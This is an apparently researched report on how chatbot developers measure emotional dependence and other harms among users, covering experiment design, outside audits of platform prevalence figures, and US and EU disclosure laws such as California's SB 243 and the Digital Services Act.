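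Following only the users whom a classifier has flagged is especially misleading, because of regression to the mean. Suppose the classifier flags 300 people in one week, of whom 100 are persistently attached and 200 are having an unusually bad week. A month later it flags only the 100. The developer could announce that two-thirds of at-risk users had improved after its mitigation, even though they would have improved without it. With a holdout, the developer could follow flagged users in both groups and credit the mitigation only with the difference in improvement between them. These users would have to be flagged before the test began, since the mitigation could affect who is flagged later.

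### Pinterest's shortcut for experiments

A company that runs hundreds of experiments can't label a large sample for each one. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe how Pinterest avoids this. An existing model gives every post a score for how likely it is to belong to a category, such as AI-generated images. Pinterest divides the scores into ranges, often ten, and uses its regular daily sample, labelled by a language model, to estimate what share of views in each range really belong to the category. It then applies those shares to every experiment:

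estimated rate = sum over score ranges of (share of the group's views in the range × rate of the category in that range)

Suppose 90% of views have low scores, 8% medium and 2% high, and the category makes up 1%, 20% and 70% of views in those ranges. The estimated rate is 0.9% + 1.6% + 1.4%, or 3.9%. If an experiment moves half of the high-scoring views into the low range, the estimate drops to about 3.2%, without anyone labeling posts from the experiment.

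Pinterest has used this method since January 2026 for about 100 experiments a day, including a company-wide holdout. In about 300 checks against direct labels, the method's 95% interval contained the directly labelled estimate 92% of the time. In an experiment that changed only the icon for hiding and reporting posts, neither method found an effect, as expected.

The method did less well at measuring the size of an effect. In an experiment that removed posts with high scores for one of two categories, it gave larger falls than direct labels did:

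| | Without the filter | With the filter | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, direct labels | 3.61% | 2.91% | 19% |
| First category, score method | 3.81% | 2.78% | 27% |
| Second category, direct labels | 1.32% | 1.01% | 24% |
| Second category, score method | 1.36% | 0.87% | 36% |

Xu and colleagues consider these results to agree in direction and size. Some of the gap may be chance, but a developer that reported a 36% fall when the real one was 24% would be overstating the decline by half. The gap may also be partly due to the filter, which removed posts according to the same scores that the method used to measure its effect.

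A more basic problem for a chatbot developer is that the method assumes a given score means the same thing in every group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for some kinds of content. For example, a post about art may be more likely to be AI-generated than a post about home decor with the same score. A mitigation that changes how emotionally dependent users write would break the assumption for the groups the developer wants to compare. The developer would then need separate expert labels for each group, which would remove most of the method's reduction in labelling.

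Pinterest also has a way to detect effects too small for one round of labels. It calculates the difference between the groups every day and tests whether the difference nearly always has the same sign. In one experiment, direct labels showed a fall of about 4% that could have been chance (p = 0.31), whereas the daily differences were consistently negative (p < 0.001). But each group contains the same people every day, so the days are not independent. If one group of 100,000 happened to start with 160 dependent users and the other with 140, the first would probably have the higher rate on all ten of the next ten days, because dependence lasts. A test that treats those days as independent would put the odds of this at about one in 500, even though an imbalance of 20 is ordinary. A chatbot developer should therefore count people over the whole test instead of counting days.

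### How a mitigation can spoil its own measure

Even a randomised experiment can mislead if the mitigation changes what the developer is able to see. Suppose a developer retrains its model to be less affectionate and tests it on 100,000 users, of whom 150 are dependent. Six months later:

| What happened | People | Still dependent? | Does the classifier flag them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 30 | No | No |
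| Stopped voicing their attachment | 40 | Yes | No |
| Moved to a companion app | 20 | Yes | No |
| Carried on as before | 60 | Yes | Yes |

The number of flagged users has fallen by 60%, but the number of dependent people has fallen by only 20%. Random assignment doesn't correct this discrepancy, because users in the holdout group still have the affectionate model and so have no reason to hide anything or leave.

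People can hide their attachment without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who used to write "goodnight, I love you" will probably stop if the chatbot now replies with a paragraph about the value of friends. To detect this, the developer can track behaviour that doesn't depend on affectionate wording, such as how often someone talks to the chatbot past midnight. If declarations of love halve but late-night chats don't, users have probably changed their wording more than their habits. Late-night use alone is a weak sign of dependence, so the developer would also need to ask users directly.

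The developer should count everyone in the group to which it first assigned them, even if they stop using the product. It can then send them all the same questionnaire, including a question about other chatbots. If it can't reach those who left, it should at least publish how many people left each group. In the example, 20 more dependent people left the group with the new model. Readers who knew that figure but nothing else about the 20 could work out that between 100 and 120 of the 150 were still dependent.

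Moving elsewhere can also mean opening a second account. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts on a phone and switch between them, with separate chats and memory. A rate per user is actually a rate per account, so someone with a work account and a personal account counts as two users. If she splits her evening chats between them, neither account may show enough signs of dependence for the classifier to flag it. A feature like this could therefore change the measured rate suddenly.

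### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had become attached to, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests, it brought the model back for paying users within days. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people.

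This was a large and sudden change for exactly the people who matter to a study of dependence. OpenAI had published that small usage share and its clinicians' comparison of GPT-4o's answers with GPT-5's. It does not appear to have reported whether GPT-4o's remaining users became less dependent afterwards, moved to another company's chatbot or became attached to the next model.

The overall rate of dependence could hardly have shown whether retiring GPT-4o reduced dependence. If one in ten of the remaining GPT-4o users were dependent, they would make up 0.01% of all users. Even if all of them recovered, an overall rate of 0.15% would fall only to 0.14%. To detect such a small change reliably, OpenAI would need to check about 2.3 million users both before and after the retirement. If it followed only the GPT-4o users, a few thousand would be enough to detect a 20% fall in their rate of dependence.

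OpenAI would also have needed a comparison group for the people who lost GPT-4o, but it removed the model for everyone on one day, so no group still had it. Equally heavy users of other models could serve as a comparison. But people who had kept choosing GPT-4o for months after newer models came out were probably attached to it in a way that others were not, so their dependence might well have followed a different course even if OpenAI had kept the model. Removing it from users in random order over two or three months would have given a much better answer, though some users would have resented losing it before others did.

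The baseline should also come from before the developer announces that it is retiring a model. People who learn that they are about to lose a model may spend the next two weeks telling it how much it means to them. A classifier would flag more of them than usual, and a comparison that started in those two weeks would exaggerate the fall that followed.

Transcripts usually miss distress at losing access. But when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, people could still use ChatGPT, so those who were upset could say so to the replacement model. OpenAI could have counted how many did and checked whether their distress ended when GPT-4o returned. A few days was too short to show whether anyone recovered, but the transcripts might have shown how many people would find the final retirement hard.

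### A plan for testing one mitigation

Pre-registration means publishing a dated study plan before collecting the results. It stops a developer from trying several definitions, groups and time periods and then reporting whichever gave the largest fall. The plan below is for an invented mitigation, a model retrained to respond less possessively to attached users and to encourage them to see other people.

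| Decision | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who were heavy users in the month before the test, with separate results by age |
| Comparison | A random half keeps the old model for six months; both halves have the same protections in a crisis |
| Main outcome | Share who report dependence on a fixed questionnaire, with a cut-off chosen in advance |
| Who counts | Everyone, in the group to which they were first assigned, including people who have left |
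| Other measures | The classifier's rate, late-night use, departures and use of other chatbots |
| Labelling | Experts label a random sample from each half without knowing which half or month it comes from |
| Condition for claiming success | The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, and the two halves answer the questionnaire at similar rates |
| Early end | The test stops if one half does clearly worse on a measure of serious harm named in the plan |
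| Publication | All the results on a fixed date, whichever way they come out |

A test restricted to heavy users needs far fewer people. If 2% of heavy users are dependent, the developer needs answers from about 17,700 people in each half to detect a 20% fall. If 40% of people answer, it has to invite about 44,000 in each half. It should also follow up with a random few hundred of those who don't answer, by telephone or with an offer of payment, to find out whether they are more dependent than those who did.

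The questionnaire is the main outcome because the retrained model could easily change what people write without changing how they feel. If the classifier's rate falls by half and the questionnaire's rate stays the same, the developer has to report that the mitigation did not work and that the classifier can no longer measure dependence among people who use the new model.

A success would apply only to heavy users, who in the earlier example make up 5% of users and about two-thirds of the dependent ones. If dependence falls by 20% among them and the developer has no evidence about anyone else, it can claim a fall of about 14% among all its users, assuming that the mitigation has no effect on the others.

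## Could outsiders check the figures?

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has followed such a plan. The developer draws the sample, runs the classifier and adds up the results, and it has a stake in what they show. Outsiders can easily check some of this work, but checking the most important parts requires access that companies have rarely given.

### Five tasks for an auditor

Suppose a developer reports that the share of its users who are emotionally dependent fell from 0.15% in spring to 0.12% in autumn. It labelled 235,000 users each time and counted 353 cases in spring and 282 in autumn. An auditor could check this in five ways, roughly in order of difficulty.

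| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Recompute the published number | The labels, any weights and the code, but no conversations |
| Confirm that the sample covered all relevant traffic | Records of total traffic, the rules for leaving users out and the program that drew the sample |
| Relabel a sample blind | Conversations from both dates, and experts who may read them |
| Challenge the definition | The classifier's full instructions, borderline examples and freedom to publish a different view |
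| Measure the harm independently | Contact with users and former users, but not necessarily any of the developer's data |

Recomputing the number catches slips in arithmetic and little else. Dividing 282 by 235,000 gives 0.12% however bad the labels are.

Checking coverage can reveal much larger errors. Suppose a tenth of users talk to the chatbot by voice, and 0.42% of them are dependent, compared with 0.12% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.15%. Over the summer, the developer launches a new voice system and forgets to connect it to the sampling program. The measured rate falls to 0.12% in autumn, although nobody has recovered and the calculations for the remaining users are correct.

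Experts could label a mix of spring and autumn conversations without knowing the dates. This blind relabelling would show whether the classifier had become stricter. Unlike the checks listed before it, it requires someone to read private chats.

Outsiders need less data to challenge the developer's definition of emotional dependence, but they need to be more independent of the developer. The developer might count only people who tell the chatbot they love it, while a psychologist would also count a man who has stopped seeing his friends. Outsiders could also measure the harm themselves by asking users, which would include people who no longer tell the chatbot they are attached to it.

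### Facebook's advisory group

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its enforcement reports, including its prevalence figures. The group's seven members came from fields such as law, criminology and economics. Facebook paid each member a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so the fee could not depend on their conclusions (Princeton University, *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report*, 2019).

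Facebook gave the group confidential descriptions of how it sampled and labelled content, more detailed breakdowns of its counts, and access to the engineers and data scientists who produced them. It gave the group no user data. Plumb (2019) wrote for Facebook, in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts*, that the group did not audit the data behind the figures and that Facebook had not set the group up to audit labelling. Facebook checked the group's report before publication only for confidential information.

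The group concluded that the measures were reasonable. On accuracy, Plumb writes in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group considered Facebook's checks on its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described". Without the data, the group couldn't find out whether Facebook had carried them out that way.

Several of the group's 15 recommendations would have made that easier to find out. The group asked Facebook to publish accuracy rates, account for changes in its rules and technology, and release anonymised versions of the data behind its figures. Facebook promised to carry out five of the 15, said it was exploring six, and was looking for alternatives to the other four. It said accuracy is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. That is true, but Facebook could have published how often its reviewers disagreed.

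The group also came close to challenging the definition when it recommended comparing reviewers' judgements with how users understood the rules. Plumb answered that many users don't know or understand the rules, so the comparison would not be a meaningful standard for Facebook. A chatbot developer could use the same argument to discount users who disagree with its classifier about whether they are dependent.

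### A statistician's view of YouTube

Google commissioned and paid for a review of YouTube's prevalence measure, the Violative View Rate. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) called the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read public and internal documents and questioned YouTube's staff. He had no access to the underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the classifier that scores videos for risk or the quality of the human reviewers' decisions.

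Within those limits, Barnett tested whether YouTube should sort views into more groups for sampling. YouTube uses four levels of risk, plus a group for videos without a score, and samples more heavily where violations are likely. Barnett invented a population of views and tried nine groups instead of five. With 4,000 sampled views a day, the standard deviation of the daily estimate fell only from 0.054 to 0.052 percentage points, so he agreed that five groups were enough.

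His figures also allow a rough check of YouTube's published margin of error. Averaging 91 days divides the daily standard deviation by about 9.5, which gives a 95% margin of 0.011 percentage points for a quarter, compared with YouTube's 0.010. But that margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers wrongly rejected one acceptable video in every 2,000 views, they would add 0.05 points to the rate, five times the published margin.

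Barnett thought such mistakes were probably uncommon, because YouTube tests its reviewers and lets them ask colleagues for help. He based this on what the company told him about its procedures, not on a sample of the reviewers' decisions. The latest rate in his paper is for the first quarter of 2021, so his endorsement doesn't explain why the rate halved that summer.

His conclusion also mistakenly puts the rate at about 0.01%, or one view in 10,000, whereas his own table gives 0.18%. He probably copied the margin of error instead. This doesn't undermine his opinion of the method, but apparently nobody checked the rate in the conclusion against the table a few pages earlier.

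### EY's opinion on Meta

When Facebook invited bids for an audit of its figures, Sarang (2020) wrote in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* that "no company should grade its own homework." Facebook chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021 and published EY's opinion a year later, 21 months after inviting bids. The opinion on the figures covers only the last quarter of 2021.

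EY went further than Facebook's advisory group or Barnett because it examined evidence for the calculations themselves. It also examined Meta's internal controls, which are routines meant to prevent and catch errors. For example, Meta computes each figure at least twice, using separate programs, and investigates any difference above 0.1%. EY concluded that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair "in all material respects".

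In its letter in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, EY states that it gives no assurance about Meta's rules or about how Meta identified and labelled the content that broke them. Calculating a figure twice doesn't reveal content that was missed or mislabelled. If reviewers miss half of the hate speech in a sample, both programs will produce half the true rate.

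Meta attached a description of its method, which EY did not examine. According to the description, at least two people label every sampled item, and a third decides if they disagree. Meta acknowledged in it that reviewers' mistakes could affect its prevalence figures, but did not say how often reviewers made mistakes. The advisory group had asked for accuracy rates three years earlier. The sample also left out some languages and some parts of Facebook and Instagram. The parts it included accounted for more than 90% of views. If they accounted for exactly 90% and had a rate of 0.05%, and the rest had a rate of 0.5%, the overall rate would be 0.095%, almost twice the published one.

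| Task | Advisory group, 2019 | Barnett, 2021 | EY, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the number | No | No | Examined the calculation for one quarter |
| Confirm coverage | Reviewed the design | Reviewed the design | Examined controls on data, not the choice of what to sample |
| Relabel blind | No | No | No |
| Challenge the definition | Suggested a comparison with users' views | No | No |
| Measure independently | No | No | No |

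The reviews give readers good reason to think that the companies used sound statistics and that Meta added up its figures correctly. They would not have settled the most important dispute about Meta's later figures, which is whether rises in violent content were real or, as Meta said, resulted from how it trained its content reviewers. Checking Meta's explanation required relabeling an old sample, and none of the outside reviewers had permission to do that.

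### An economist and OpenAI's data

The best-known case of an outsider working with a chatbot developer's figures is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of ordinary use that the Harvard economist David Deming wrote with economists at OpenAI and others. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), Deming was presenting his research at OpenAI in spring 2025 when the company's chief economist proposed a joint study of its internal data.

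The researchers never saw what users had written, according to the HBS AI Institute. Software stripped out personal information, and language models labelled the messages. The researchers also used a data clean room, a secure environment that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University. Deming says in *I Read the AI Usage Reports* that nobody at any AI company has ever paid him.

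Since nobody could read the real messages, the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Deming reports that human raters agreed with the model more often than with one another. That is reassuring for a common and fairly plain category, such as requests for help with writing. It is much weaker evidence for a rare harm, because a public collection may contain few cases of it and the users knew that others would read their chats.

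Deming was a co-author, not an auditor. A co-author can object to a poor method or refuse to sign a misleading paper, and his reputation suffers if the paper is wrong. But if he never sees the conversations, he can't notice that a classifier has mistaken fiction for a confession. He also can't freely choose the subject, because the company decides which data to share.

The clean room's minimum could also limit the results if OpenAI invited a psychologist to study emotional dependence on the same terms. If the minimum applied to the number of dependent users, and 0.15% of users were dependent, the psychologist could get results only for groups of about 67,000 people or more. ChatGPT's users as a whole would easily meet that threshold, but a sample of people over 65 who use voice mode might not.

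### Yearly audits under EU law

The European Union already requires audits of the largest online services. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society, reduce them, and pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year. The audit reports are public. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that auditors must have no conflicts of interest, and that companies must give them the data and access to premises they need.

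The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). On average, auditors judged that companies had met more than 85% of the requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

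Those results are little help in judging whether published harm rates are right. In its risk assessment for the Commission, Google (2024) listed YouTube's Violative View Rate under the heading "Measuring Success". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of YouTube dealt mainly with the procedures YouTube had used to assess its risks. EY inspected how YouTube scored each risk, but apparently did not work out for itself how large the risks were. It also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms.

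EY's audit of Facebook skipped the articles on assessing and reducing risks because the Commission was investigating Facebook under them and might turn up evidence EY didn't have. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the law and argues that these are exactly the duties an auditor should examine. The gap would matter even more for emotional dependence. If the Commission opened an investigation into how ChatGPT affects users' mental health, an auditor who followed EY's example would say nothing on that subject.

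Auditors also avoided challenging definitions. EY agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, and where Meta had defined a vague term, EY quoted Meta's definition. For example, Facebook took "timely" in one article of the law to mean within 72 hours. An auditor who took the same approach with a chatbot developer would check whether the developer had followed its own definition of emotional reliance, even if that definition left out most dependent people.

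FTI Consulting audited X more strictly. It did not skip the articles under investigation, and it reported that it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments. X later changed its auditor, while Google reappointed EY for its second audit. X's reasons may have had nothing to do with FTI's findings, but the European Commission's detailed rules define the auditor as an organisation that the company itself "has contracted", so any auditor knows that a client can replace it the next year.

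Zornetta defends auditing a company's procedures by comparing it with banking, where auditors examine how a bank monitors suspicious payments instead of reviewing every payment. She also found that the first audits uncovered significant discrepancies in how companies met their duties to publish information. The comparison works well for counts, such as how many posts a company removed. It works less well for prevalence, because two careful reviewers can disagree about whether someone is dependent on a chatbot in a way they wouldn't about the size of a payment. Zornetta notes that financial auditors rely on standards developed over decades, and that auditors of online platforms have nothing comparable. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, also complains that the first reports contained little about the data, measures and methods behind them.

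Outsiders can do some checking without an auditor. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) compares Instagram's transparency reports, records of individual moderation decisions and risk assessments, all of which it has to disclose. If a company's summary gives a million removals and its records contain 600,000, at least one of them is wrong. This check works only if the company publishes data on the same activity in more than one form. There is only one published estimate of dependence on ChatGPT, so readers have nothing to compare it with.

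### Is ChatGPT covered?

Outsiders could partly check the figures. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing negative effects on users' mental well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law requires a yearly audit, so the first one may not be finished until early 2028.

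Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the audit will have to cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law's definition of a search engine fits ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but does not clearly fit its ordinary chats. A narrow reading has a precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages. But the law also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could count as one. The answer matters a great deal for emotional dependence, because people become attached to a chatbot by talking to it rather than by using it to search the web.

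The DSA also gives researchers two kinds of access to data. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profits, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. They can study Reddit posts this way, but this access is almost useless for studying private chats. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study the risks listed in the law or to judge whether a company's mitigations are adequate. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this second kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

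A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for its monthly counts of users with signs of emotional reliance and for its classifier's error rates. Neither request would intrude on anyone's privacy, and the data would answer several questions that OpenAI's October 2025 post left open. A request to read conversations would be far more sensitive, and OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover them.

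### Fingerprints made in advance

Some technical methods could let an auditor check more while trusting the developer less. One of the simplest uses a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same string. It works as a fingerprint of the file. A developer could use it as follows:

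1. Before measuring anything, it publishes fingerprints of the classifier, including the instructions and the model version, and of a coded list of all eligible accounts.
2. A public source of chance, such as a later lottery draw, determines which accounts on the list enter the sample.
3. The developer labels the sample, publishes the rate and adds a fingerprint of the labels.
4. An auditor later receives the files in private and checks that they match the fingerprints.

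This would stop a developer from drawing samples until one gave a favorable result. With 235,000 users and a true rate of 0.15%, the number of cases has a standard deviation of about 19 across samples. If the developer secretly drew 20 samples and reported the lowest, it would typically find about 318 cases instead of 353, and could announce a 10% fall when nothing had changed. Outsiders could also use the fingerprints to check whether the developer had rewritten the classifier's instructions after seeing the results.

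But a fingerprint can't show that a classifier is any good. A developer could also publish fingerprints of 20 classifiers and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. To prevent this, the developer would have to say in advance which fingerprint belongs to which figure.

With a slightly more elaborate fingerprint, users could check that their own accounts were on the list without seeing anyone else's. If the developer had left out a random 5% of accounts, there would be only a 0.6% chance that 100 volunteers would all find theirs listed. If it had left out only voice users, the volunteers would have to include a voice user to notice. The check would not detect a developer that listed an account but omitted half of its chats.

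### Letting auditors run their own classifier

A secure room is an environment, usually on the developer's computers, where an auditor can analyse data but take away only approved totals. OpenAI's clean room was one version. A more ambitious version would let the auditor run their own classifier, which uses a different definition, on the developer's conversations from both dates.

Suppose the developer's classifier shows a fall of 20%, but the auditor's classifier, which also counts people who say they have given up friends or hobbies, shows a fall of 3%. Readers would then know that most of the improvement depends on the developer's definition. The auditor could also run the developer's old classifier on the new conversations to find out whether an update to the classifier had lowered the rate.

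The three outside groups that studied Claude in 2026 came fairly close to this, but they could not read the conversations. An auditor with the same restriction would learn that two classifiers disagree but not which one is wrong. If both used the same language model, they might agree and miss the same people. The auditor therefore needs some conversations that experts can read, probably from users who have consented.

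The developer also supplies the data in the room. An auditor can't find dependence in conversations that are missing from it, so the checks on coverage are still needed.

Facebook considered something similar after its advisory group asked for data. Plumb wrote that the company was exploring either a public release or access by application, like the access governments give researchers to sensitive records. For chat logs, access by application seems far safer, because readers can often recognise someone from their story even without a name.

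### Planted test conversations

An auditor can also test a measuring system on cases whose answers it already knows. This has been done at Meta, which in 2022 settled a case with the US Department of Justice over how it showed housing adverts to different groups of people. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer under the settlement, used artificial data it had created to check whether Meta's programs calculated the agreed measures correctly. Guidehouse took some of the settings, such as a probability threshold of 50%, from Meta's account of what the company had worked out with the department.

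For a chatbot, the auditor could write the chat histories of 200 invented people who are clearly dependent on it. If the classifier flags 160 of them, its recall on these cases is 80%, plus or minus five or six points. If it flags only 120 of the same histories six months later, it has become less sensitive, and part of any fall published for that period is due to the classifier missing more cases.

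The auditor's test histories have to go directly into the sample. If the auditor instead opened 200 accounts on a service with 900 million weekly users, a random sample of 235,000 would probably include none of them. Whoever labels the sample must not know which histories the auditor planted.

Finished conversation histories test only the classifier. Live accounts, on which actors or programs talk to the chatbot, also test whether conversations reach the classifier. Common Sense Media used live accounts to test ChatGPT's warnings to parents. Results from live accounts are harder to compare over time, because each new model replies differently and this changes the course of the conversation.

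The main weakness of planted cases is that somebody has to invent them. An actor can easily write "I can't sleep without talking to you", but a real user might show the same dependence by gradually ceasing to mention anyone else over three months. Scripts can also go out of date if real users change how they write. A classifier could then keep catching 80% of the planted cases while the share of real cases it catches falls from 80% to 40%.

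Planted conversations are also an inefficient way to measure false positives, because an auditor would have to write thousands of harmless histories to find a few mistakes.

### Doing without the developer

Donated chat logs are the easiest way for outsiders to read real conversations without a developer's permission. Experts can label the conversations, debate definitions and ask the donors how they are doing. If a developer has published its classifier's instructions, as Anthropic did for the study of disempowerment, researchers can run the instructions on the donated chats and measure how often the classifier's labels differ from the experts'.

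Donated logs can't be used to calculate a rate of harm for all users. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study took part because chatbots had harmed them, so the share of them who were harmed doesn't show how common harm is among users generally. The largest donation described earlier came from 1,252 ChatGPT users. Even if they had been a perfect random sample, only about two of them would have shown emotional reliance in a given week by OpenAI's estimate, which is too few to detect a 20% fall. Donors may also delete their most embarrassing chats before handing over the rest.

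Independent researchers come closest to measuring the harm itself when they survey the same random sample of the public every few months. A developer can't influence the survey's results by changing its classifier or its model's tone. If the developer's own figures fell by half over two years while the survey's stayed level, readers should trust the survey more, provided its sample was large enough.

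An outside survey panel would have to be very large to detect a modest decline. If 2% of heavy users are dependent, a panel with 2,000 heavy users would contain about 40 dependent people, and it could reliably detect a fall only if the rate dropped by a little more than half. The first wave of the Neely Center's survey had 1,965 people, most of whom would not be heavy users of any one chatbot. A panel also can't show which of a developer's many changes caused a fall, because only the developer knows who received which version and when.

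Lawsuits can reveal what a company knew, because in many American cases the parties can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This evidence can show whether a developer measured dependence every month but published only the good months, which neither a panel nor donated chats could show. One allegation in the New Mexico case against Meta concerned this kind of gap between what a company measures and what it publishes.

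Courts are a poor source of regular figures, however. Documents come out years late, judges often keep them sealed, and lawyers pick the ones that help their side. A 1% dependence rate on an internal slide may come from a rough early classifier that the company rightly abandoned. A settlement can work better if it requires repeated checks, as Meta's did. Guidehouse verified Meta's measures for a set reporting period, so the check didn't depend on which documents had surfaced.

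## What do law and self-interest lead developers to disclose?

An auditor can't check a figure that a developer never publishes. From 2027, at least three American states will require developers to publish how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services, but not how often users become emotionally dependent or are harmed in other ways. Developers mostly choose what else to publish, and a developer whose rate of harm is high or uncertain has good reasons to keep it private.

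### California's count of referrals

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its developer designed it for.

From 1 July 2027, each developer must report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The only number in the report is how many times the developer referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The rest describes how the developer handles conversations about suicide.

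A count of referrals can make a worse chatbot look safer. Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal intent during the year. The first chatbot refers 1,400 of them to a crisis line, along with 2,000 people who were joking or writing fiction. The second refers 600 of them and 200 people who were in no danger. If nobody gets more than one referral, the developers report 3,400 and 800 referrals. The second chatbot has the lower count, but it missed 900 people in danger, compared with 100 for the first.

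SB 243 doesn't require developers to report how many people used each chatbot or how many of them expressed suicidal intent, and readers would need both numbers to calculate a rate. It also limits the report to the listed items, so a developer that wanted to disclose these numbers would have to publish them somewhere else. The law doesn't specify whether to count referrals worldwide or only those to Californians. Developers must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report the result.

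Lawmakers had considered better counts. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second count would have been especially useful because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour and not only its users' distress. That version also required independent audits. Another California Legislature analysis lists the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch among the supporters of a version with audits, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet as its opponents. Lawmakers later replaced both counts with the number of referrals and dropped the audits.

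### Other laws and inquiries

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve state laws passed by September required chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to help. Most also had extra protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. A developer can take such measures without finding out whether fewer teenagers are dependent.

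The table compares the main reporting duties, including the Oregon and Washington duties that *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) lists alongside California's.

| Law or inquiry | What a developer has to report | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referrals in the previous year | The public, through a state office |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Crisis referrals in the previous year | The public, on a website |
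| Washington, HB 2225 | Crisis referrals in the previous year | The public, on the developer's website and in its app |
| California, Adam's Law | Findings of a child safety audit | The state attorney general; the public gets a high-level summary |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2025 | How the company measures and limits harm | The Commission, which may publish a summary |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The European Commission |

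Even the three referral counts won't be comparable. Washington's law covers eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot may make more referrals there. Oregon's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, including by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might therefore need to publish a count in Washington but not in Oregon.

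New York's 2025 law requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists no section on reporting. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that another New York law will ban a dozen kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* adds that developers will have to delete data on users' ages after checking them. Deleting the data protects privacy but may prevent a developer from publishing separate rates of harm for younger and older teenagers.

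The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, came closer to asking for rates. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. A company's answer could include its harm rates. But the FTC generally keeps individual answers confidential, and a similar inquiry into social media, begun in December 2020, took almost four years to produce a public report.

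The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the European Commission about serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Incident reports can alert officials to a new danger, but they leave out people whose harm the developer never learns about. They are especially likely to miss emotional dependence, because a person who sees friends a little less each month may never have an incident to report.

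### What Adam's Law adds

California's newest chatbot law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the law. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a developer that allows child users must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers, including severe psychological or emotional harm.

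The law defines that harm by its effect on "a reasonable child". A developer might argue that this excludes a child who became dependent because he was unusually lonely, although such children are probably most at risk. The developer also has to publish only a safety policy, not the assessment, and the policy can describe its protections without showing how well they work.

Independent audits are required every two years, beginning by 2029, or sooner if a substantial change increases the risk to children. Developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor must describe how the developer tested whether its mitigations worked. This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing whether a harm has declined, but a developer could meet the requirement by testing the chatbot's answers without measuring what happened to its users. An earlier version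 required yearly audits and public reporting by the attorney general, according to the California Senate.

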